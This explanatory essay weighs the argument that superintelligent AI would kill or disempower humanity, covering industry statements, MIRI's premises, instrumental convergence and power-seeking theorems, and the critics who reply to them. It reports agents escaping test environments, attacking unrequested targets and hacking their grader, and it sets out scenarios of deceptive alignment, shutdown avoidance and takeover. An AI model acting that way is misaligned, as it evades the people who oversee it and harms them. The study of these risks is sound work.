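# The argument that advanced AI will exterminate humanity, and the case against making it the main AI concern

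## What the extinction claim says and who makes it

The extinction claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may soon far exceed human abilities, escape human control and kill everyone. It concerns the systems that companies expect to build in the coming years more than the ones they sell today. A few mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s. By 2026, senior staff at the companies building AI were making the claim in public.

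On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, after three years there and at its rival OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he considered the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it a sham. In his view, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and private companies should not be making this decision alone.

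Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

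*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Other news had already primed the public for such a warning. Earlier that summer, within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from these companies since 2023.

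These statements are good evidence that senior researchers sincerely hold the view, but much weaker evidence that it is right. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that people who work with unreleased models deserve a hearing.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can. A superintelligence is far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some experts use the word for a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

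An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. If a programmer gives one a bug report, it might search the code, edit it, run the tests and try again until they pass. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. An agent can be capable without being aligned if it is very good at reaching a goal that nobody meant to give it. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

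Loss of control is harder to define. In the extinction debate it usually means a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and found that even authors who discuss the subject at length rarely establish what control is. They define it as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance if AI disrupted the food supply badly enough. Systems far short of superintelligence could cause such a loss. This wider definition can be useful, but it also covers many events that nobody would call a takeover.

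Extinction is the death of every human being, though the word is often used loosely for any enormous disaster. A catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people would not be extinction, because about 80 million would survive. "Existential catastrophe" is a broader term that covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important.

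### Three claims under one name

The boldest version of the claim is that extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence. It gives no date. Because it is conditional, a person could accept it and still expect humanity to survive because they think governments will forbid building superintelligence.

A more modest claim is that extinction is likely enough to be a priority for governments. Someone who puts the chance at two percent can hold this view, because two percent is a high probability for the death of everyone. Hubinger's estimate of "above 10 percent" fits this claim, since it is far from near certainty. Unlike the conditional claim, his estimate covers a set period, so it already accounts for how likely he thinks it is that anyone will build superintelligence within the decade.

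Another claim is that people will probably lose power over their own future permanently, whether or not anyone dies. Chin and colleagues summarize two accounts of how this might happen. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes between domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where they play the main part in settling humanity's future. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that requires no single attack. The economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences as AI spreads through them, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

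Writers often merge these claims. Amadori and colleagues put extinction and permanent disempowerment under the heading "extinction doctrine", and Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Merging them makes sense for someone who regards both outcomes as intolerable, but it makes evidence harder to weigh. Proof that some humans would survive any conceivable attack would refute the prediction of extinction but not the prediction of disempowerment. Likewise, a good reason to think that alignment might succeed is evidence against the claim that disaster is nearly certain, but it does little to show that the danger is too small to bother with.

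### A short history

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the later debate is about whether that condition would be met.

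Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned the idea into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent system need not have humane goals, and that systems with very different goals would have reason to try to survive and gain resources. Readers well outside philosophy took up the book, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released the Statement on AI Risk. In its single sentence, the signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they rank that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. They included more than 100 professors of AI, among them the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of the three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei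 of Anthropic. David Krueger, the AI researcher who proposed the format, wanted a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. The sentence contains no probability, date or account of how the deaths would happen, so signing it commits a person only to the claim that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, denied that the signatories were ranking extinction above other harms and listed misinformation and cyberattacks among the "important and urgent risks from AI".

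In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known defence of the view that advanced AI is nearly certain to cause human extinction. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it or how good their intentions were. They want an international halt to its development.

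A year later, in the same week as Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that since about the summer of 2026, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse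 to follow as capabilities grew.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with governments' help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei distinguished limiting the pace of progress from halting it. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from them, and he believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

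### What company leaders have endorsed

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon says that serious leaders in the industry are "on record" as expecting the potential for human extinction. That is plainly true of 2023, when they signed the Statement. Their comments in 2026 are more guarded and mostly concern control.

Amodei rejects near certainty, and in January 2026 he described the conviction that doom is inevitable as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" (Amodei, 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*). In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" and that the right choices can make the risks "very small" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He also disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei thus holds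 the priority claim but is quite confident that careful developers can reduce the danger, noticeably more so than his employee Hubinger.

In a September post, Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). He then named two ways in which AI could go "very badly" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). People could lose control of AI, or AI could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. The second fear resembles what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the view that the first builder of superintelligence keeps control of it and gains overwhelming power over everyone else. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, using the vocabulary of disempowerment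 to propose limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman has not treated the danger as a reason to give up the technology. In October he told Politico that the world "should accept some harm from AI" for the sake of its benefits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He worried that no one is prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. He promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and thought broader interventions were also needed.

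The most direct recent statement from Google DeepMind comes from Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, who said in August 2026 that the chance of AI causing human extinction is not zero, according to *Google DeepMind yöneticisini geceleri uyutmayan iki yapay zekâ sorunu* (Oral, 2026). This is a very weak claim that many critics of the extinction argument could accept. Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, and Altman both said they agreed with Amodei's September assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is the exception among the American company heads compared in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). He sees the danger as concentrated power and wants to give billions of people a superintelligence of their own to counter it.

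None of these executives says in the statements quoted here that extinction is nearly certain. Coxon says this is because many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. Outsiders cannot check that, and the public statements are equally consistent with the executives meaning exactly what they say.

### The critics

One group of critics says that the argument is too vague to test and that it treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. Another, led by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sees AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, that will spread slowly enough for people to govern it by familiar means. A third, which includes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the media scholar Dave Karpf, objects that talk of extinction draws attention from existing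 harms and leaves too much power with the companies issuing the warnings. Some in this group regard such talk as marketing. Discussing Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

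## The argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone

In February 2025, seven months before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a shorter statement of the same argument on its website. In MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond soon and aggressively. The argument has five premises:

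1. AI ability will not stop at the human level.
2. Very capable AI systems will pursue goals persistently.
3. Training shapes what a system does without fixing what it aims at, so its goals will differ from the ones its developers intended.
4. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals will take the resources and control that people need in order to live.
5. Nobody will be able to correct the first serious failure.

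The argument holds only if all five premises are true, so its conclusion can be no more certain than the least certain premise. If each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five have a 59 percent chance of being true together. To reach 90 percent overall, each would need a chance of about 98 percent. MIRI does not calculate its figure this way, but argues that most of the goals a superintelligence might have, and most ways of pursuing them, lead to the same result.

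### Ability and goals

In some narrow fields, AI has gone quickly from below human ability to above it. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no prior training in the board game Go and within three days played it better than any person. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add computing power to an AI system far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain, which has to fit through the birth canal. MIRI also expects AI systems to speed up their own improvement.

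MIRI pictures a superintelligence as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, which comes to about 200 years' worth of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that their technology would not advance at the same rate, because experiments would still take time. It expects such fast thinkers to need fewer and smaller experiments, though how many fewer and how much smaller is an open question.

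MIRI calls a system "goal-oriented" if it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. The system need not have feelings or human-like desires. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays to win, looks ahead for obstacles and changes its plan when an opponent blocks it. MIRI argues that long projects in a changing world require the same persistence, so a system that can finish them will have it.

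Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a system could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. The philosopher Christian Tarsney grants that nobody has settled whether high ability requires goals. But he points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that companies will probably choose to build systems that have goals, because an AI agent that carries out complex plans can replace human labor. This makes the premise that advanced AI will have goals plausible for some systems.

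However, the chess example is weaker than it looks. Stockfish calculates only what happens on the board, so it never tries to stop anyone from closing the program. The extinction argument depends on systems having goals that concern the wider world and last beyond a single task. Demand for agents that can run long projects is a reason to expect some systems with such goals, but it does not show that every very capable system will have them.

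### Why the goals would be wrong

Engineers write a learning algorithm that adjusts a modern AI model's internal numbers until its outputs score well. They do not write the model's goals, and they cannot yet read those goals from the numbers. Soares discusses how this makes AI systems "grown not crafted" in *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the book.

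MIRI divides the problem into outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal to train for, and inner alignment, which is getting a chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty. Training rewards behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior.

MIRI supports this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who care about many other things. For example, people evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food because such food was usually nutritious, but the same taste now draws them to junk food. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful might acquire a different aim that leads to helpful behavior during training but not later. MIRI admits that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. Evolution also had no engineers watching the results and adjusting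 the process, so the analogy shows how training could go wrong but is weaker evidence of how often it will.

Simple AI systems have gone wrong in roughly this way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and that put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

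Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that such errors will continue but doubts that they will become as large as the argument requires. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens nobody. To pose the danger the argument describes, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed everything people care about. Thorstad thinks that training on a wide range of human knowledge makes this less likely. He tested this with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI system told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same goal and asked whether it would do this. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

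MIRI responds to such evidence by arguing that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. That is true, so one conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but it doesn't follow that the system lacks those values. A system that understands a request well is at least unlikely to cause disaster by taking it too literally, so the remaining danger is that it understands what people want and pursues something else.

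*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how such an aim could survive training. A system with a misaligned goal might predict that its supervisors will penalize bad behavior, so it would behave well and earn high reward. The reward would strengthen the misaligned goal, so more training could entrench it instead of removing it. When the system detected that training had ended, it would seek power more directly.

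### Resources and the first failure

A superintelligence could kill people without hating them. People depend on air, water, food and sunlight, which it could put to other uses. Yudkowsky writes that people are themselves "made out of atoms which it can use for something else." It would also have a reason to remove people if they could build a rival with different goals. MIRI adds that even a system too powerful for anyone to threaten might build self-replicating machinery so quickly that waste heat and pollution made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

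Some optimists reply that a superintelligence would gain from trading with people. They appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still benefit from trading with someone who is worse at everything. MIRI answers that the principle fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one, as when people who had cars turned their surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

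MIRI also denies that ignorance about a system's goals makes good and bad outcomes equally likely. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but its odds of winning are not 50 percent. MIRI argues that most possible states of the world contain no living people, so most goals, if pursued far enough, would leave no one alive. This reasoning assumes that a system's goals are something like a random draw from all possible goals, and critics have focused on that assumption.

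The premise about the first failure explains why MIRI does not expect engineers to learn from their mistakes as they have with other technologies. A system that cannot take over has reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behavior reveals little about what it would do if it could. Any theory of how its behavior would change could be truly tested only once a superintelligence was able to take over, and if the theory were wrong, there might be nobody left to revise it. Even recognizing the danger in time might not be enough, because a cautious company could stop while its competitors carried on.

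How much this matters depends on how suddenly such an opportunity arrives. One reader, commenting on *The Problem* on the online forum LessWrong, argued that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover seem about three times less likely. Amodei's plan to slow development relies on a similar hope that researchers can learn about dangerous systems from slightly weaker ones. MIRI thinks the most important lessons from weaker systems will not apply to the dangerous ones.

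### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Two older ideas support the premises about wrong goals and resources. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi, and nobody can assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is morally right and do it.

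But the thesis concerns what is possible, and does not show that a superintelligence with inhuman goals is likely. Gallow notes that if developers train a system for a task, it may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it further. The means Bostrom lists are survival, keeping one's present goals, improving one's thinking, better technology and more resources. Russell illustrates the first with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Keeping one's goals helps in a similar way, because a paperclip maker reprogrammed to hate paperclips would make fewer of them, so it has reason to resist the change.

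The idea is intuitive, but Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would be useful to agents with many different goals to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. A system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a stockpile of resources, since collecting one would delay the milk.

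Thorstad adds that seeking some power is far from seeking enough to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of the world. The extinction argument therefore depends on the claim that many AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, which Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit." He holds that none of the leading arguments he examines establishes this claim.

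Other philosophers have questioned the argument's foundations. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts can support the frightening conclusions. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that a rational agent must try to preserve its goals.

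### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalized instrumental convergence mathematically. They used a Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent acting in a world that has a limited number of states. The agent's action determines the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate, γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. As γ approaches 1, which policy is optimal depends almost entirely on long-run average reward, and hence on where the agent ends up.

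Suppose an agent can go left, which shuts it down permanently, or right, to a junction where it can settle for good in outcome A, B or C. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so suppose a computer draws a reward for each of the four outcomes at random, all from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. An optimal agent goes left in the one case out of four where shutdown is the best outcome, and right in the other three. With n outcomes on the right, the agent avoids shutdown in n/(n + 1) of cases, which is 99 percent if there are 99 outcomes.

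The theorem does not depend on any particular distribution. Four different rewards, such as 1, 4, 7 and 10, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give the 10 to shutdown, and the other 18 give it to A, B or C. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favor an action, they mean most of the rearrangements of any given set of rewards.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure the power an agent has in state s as follows:

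POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onward, with later rewards discounted. R(s) is the reward for being in that state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward in the example is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. At the junction its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

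Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where an agent can shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. That is a separate question from whether an agent avoids shutdown, because the example includes nobody else to harm, and outcome A could be something harmless, such as a lifetime of gardening.

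### Random goals and trained goals

Developers do not choose an AI system's goals at random. Thorstad considers a man who can help an old woman across the street or rob her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but his upbringing and capacity to learn made that swap unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create more ways to rearrange his values so that he prefers a crime, but it would not make him more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same is true of AI systems that learn values from reasonably good training.

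Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some rearrangements may be more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) reply more fully in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider only goals that fit the agent's training, meaning goals for which its behavior in training was the best possible. Several goals can usually fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

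Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to states it never encountered in training. Any goal that fits the training and favors shutdown can be altered by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a new state to which the agent can keep returning. The altered goal still fits the training, since the rewards for the states the agent visited in training are unchanged. But it favors avoiding shutdown, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly. If there are n suitable states, every goal that favors shutdown has n altered versions that do not. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore favor avoiding shutdown, which is three in four when n is 3, as in the example above.

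This result takes training into account, which the original theorem was criticized for ignoring, but it assumes that the agent acquires at random one of the goals that fit its training, and that no state from training can be reached from the new situation. Few, if any, ordinary situations seem that unfamiliar for a model trained on a vast range of human writing. The defender's best example is a real opportunity to take over the world, which no developer can include in training. The main dispute is whether decent behavior in familiar situations would carry over to that one, and neither theorem helps settle it. Thorstad expects broad training to help it carry over, while MIRI expects a superintelligence to behave well only until the opportunity comes.

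Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts outcomes. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland contains 97 such states and there are three outcomes outside it, the best of the 100 outcomes lies in Dreamland 97 percent of the time. By the theorem's reasoning, a designer could make most agents harmless by adding enough sheep-counting states. A defender could reasonably reply that a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same. But that reply relies on knowing something about what the agent values, and the theorem was supposed to work without such knowledge.

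Gallow thinks the concern about training is fair but sets it aside. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random and asks whether disaster would still follow. He finds that in a one-off choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. He identifies only three general biases: toward actions that leave less to chance, toward keeping present desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. The third is consistent with the three-in-four example.

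But Gallow argues that a preference for more choices is different from a preference for survival. Suppose an agent can either stay safely alive, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Roulette opens up more possible choices, so an agent biased toward having more choices would tend to play. Killing everyone might also leave an agent with fewer choices, because people force decisions on it. And an outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

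Tarsney defends part of the original idea against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He defines one position as more powerful than another if an agent in it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes. If an agent can achieve everything in one position that it could in another, the first is at least as good, whatever the agent's goal.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. An agent that is content with nearly any outcome mainly wants the ability to rule out a few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the ability to make a few excellent ones more likely. If one option offers protection against terrible outcomes and the other offers a better chance at excellent ones, nobody can tell which the agent will choose without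 knowing its goals.

The problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. An agent with almost any goal would prefer absolute power to almost any other position, unless it is already doing well without such power or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Instrumental convergence would then predict the behavior of a superintelligence with a real chance of controlling the world fairly well, but not that of an AI system among many rivals of similar strength. The premise about resources therefore depends heavily on the premise about ability. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument because he thinks alignment may not be hard.

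### Agents that are not optimal

The original theorem applies only to optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that real AI systems are rarely optimal. Krakovna and Kramar, citing a later essay by Turner, add that a trained system may not even try to maximize the reward its developers used in training.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to agents that are not optimal. They found that it depends on whether a decision procedure is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. The four-outcome example shows why optimality is unnecessary. An agent that always settles for the second-best outcome also avoids shutdown three times in four, because the second-best outcome is equally likely to be any of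 the four.

This extension largely answers the objection about optimality. It also shows that the tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side and has little to do with intelligence. An extension of this kind cannot answer Thorstad's complaint, because the same question of how likely each setting is applies to retargetable agents.

### No drive to survive

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that people fear AI because they imagine it is like them. In his view, evolution gave animals a drive to survive, and machines won't have one unless someone builds it in. Turner and colleagues cite a 2019 essay by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador as an example of the view that worries about power-seeking come from anthropomorphism.

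The four-outcome example shows that an agent can avoid shutdown without fearing death or being rewarded for staying alive. The agent avoids shutdown only because it usually prefers one of the other outcomes. MIRI makes the same point without mathematics, arguing that a highly capable system needs no instinct for self-preservation if continuing to run helps it achieve its goal.

LeCun is right that survival would not be an end in itself for such a system. Unlike an instinct, which operates regardless of the task, its motive to survive would be only as strong as the goal that survival serves. A system whose goal is to finish a report by noon has little reason to resist shutdown at one o'clock. A designer might also give a system a strong dislike of seeking power, which Tarsney agrees would weaken any prediction based only on how useful power is. How real AI agents behave when someone tries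 to switch them off is better evidence on this point than either LeCun's objection or the theorem.

### The moderate version

Someone who claims only that extinction is likely enough to be a priority can be less confident in every premise. If each of the five premises had a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of extinction would be about 3 percent. MIRI would regard that as far too low, but it is enough for this weaker claim.

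The premise about goals then requires only that companies build some agents with long-range aims, which they have strong commercial reasons to do. As Tarsney puts the argument, the premise about training needs to show only that developers cannot be extremely confident before release that they have removed a dangerous tendency, rather than that the goals will be wrong. He remarks that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power "would be more than enough to worry about". The argument also allows for correction after a failure in most cases, but not in all. If the LessWrong commenter is right that three years of near-human AI would cut the risk to a third, MIRI's figure of 90 percent would still be 30 percent.

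The premise about resources is harder to relax. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. They observe that states also seek power but do not necessarily destroy all their competitors, and may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. If AI systems cared even slightly about human beings, humans could lose control but survive.

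For this reason, some versions of the argument reach a different conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version is Thorstad's main target, argues from the feasibility of powerful AI agents, the incentives to build them and the difficulty of aligning them to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. This conclusion doesn't require anyone to die, but the argument must show that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Adam Bales has argued that many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of one.

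Thorstad's criticism weakens the moderate version less than it weakens MIRI's. He shows that the leading arguments do not establish that many AI systems would seek catastrophic amounts of power, but he does not show that the chance is tiny. Anyone who claims near certainty needs an argument that does establish this, while someone who claims a few percent can rely on a weaker one. The moderate version still needs some positive reason to think that power-seeking could go that far, because a possibility that nobody has ruled out could have a probability close to zero.

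Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, avoids this difficulty by dropping the premises about goals. He argues that the danger comes from the power superintelligence would confer and from how easily people could then create dangerous technologies. In this version, an AI that did exactly what it was told could still lead to extinction if the wrong person gave the orders. Nielsen thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible, when the risk does not depend on one. He also warns that much alignment research, though well meant, speeds progress toward catastrophic abilities.

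## The objection that the argument is vague and cannot be tested

Some critics of the extinction argument think its premises are too vague to be right or wrong. They make three separate complaints, and answering one may not answer the others. The first is that key terms such as "intelligence" have no clear definition. The second is that defenders of the argument offer parables and analogies where a scientist would offer data. The third is that no observation anyone could make before the predicted extinction would count against the theory.

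### What "intelligence" means

People use the word "intelligence" in at least two ways. It can mean performance on tasks that can be scored, such as proving theorems or fixing software, or the ability to get what one wants in the world, even when others resist. Anyone can see AI systems becoming more intelligent in the first sense, but it takes further evidence to show that a system with very high scores could overpower humanity. A superintelligence in the second sense would win almost any conflict by definition, but nobody can simply assume that today's systems are turning into one. The charge of vagueness is strongest if the extinction argument uses evidence about the first kind of intelligence to draw a conclusion about the second.

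MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones." An AI with far greater military capacity than humanity would obviously be dangerous if it were hostile. But whether better language models will lead to such a system is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition.

Arepo (2026) makes the same complaint about instrumental convergence in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that people have used the term so vaguely that it may never have yielded a real prediction. He also groups it with other sweeping claims that people made before they had any evidence, which he thinks have rarely come true. The charge of vagueness applies more to Bostrom's informal version than to the theorem by Turner and colleagues, which defines power exactly.

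### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has made the point about intelligence for years. His main opponent in 2026 was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over the world. They had already disagreed in 2022 about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in that discussion, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022) that Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders, and he and Alexander by its abilities.

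On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, accusing him of calling people who fear AI paranoid and preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates "are a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce complex issues to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He denied having attacked Alexander personally but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

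Pinker objected that such scenarios depend on the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and then to a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. It is also limited by what it knows about the world, which it can learn only by observation and experiment. A system that had read every medical paper, for instance, would still have to give a new drug to patients and wait to find out whether it was safe.

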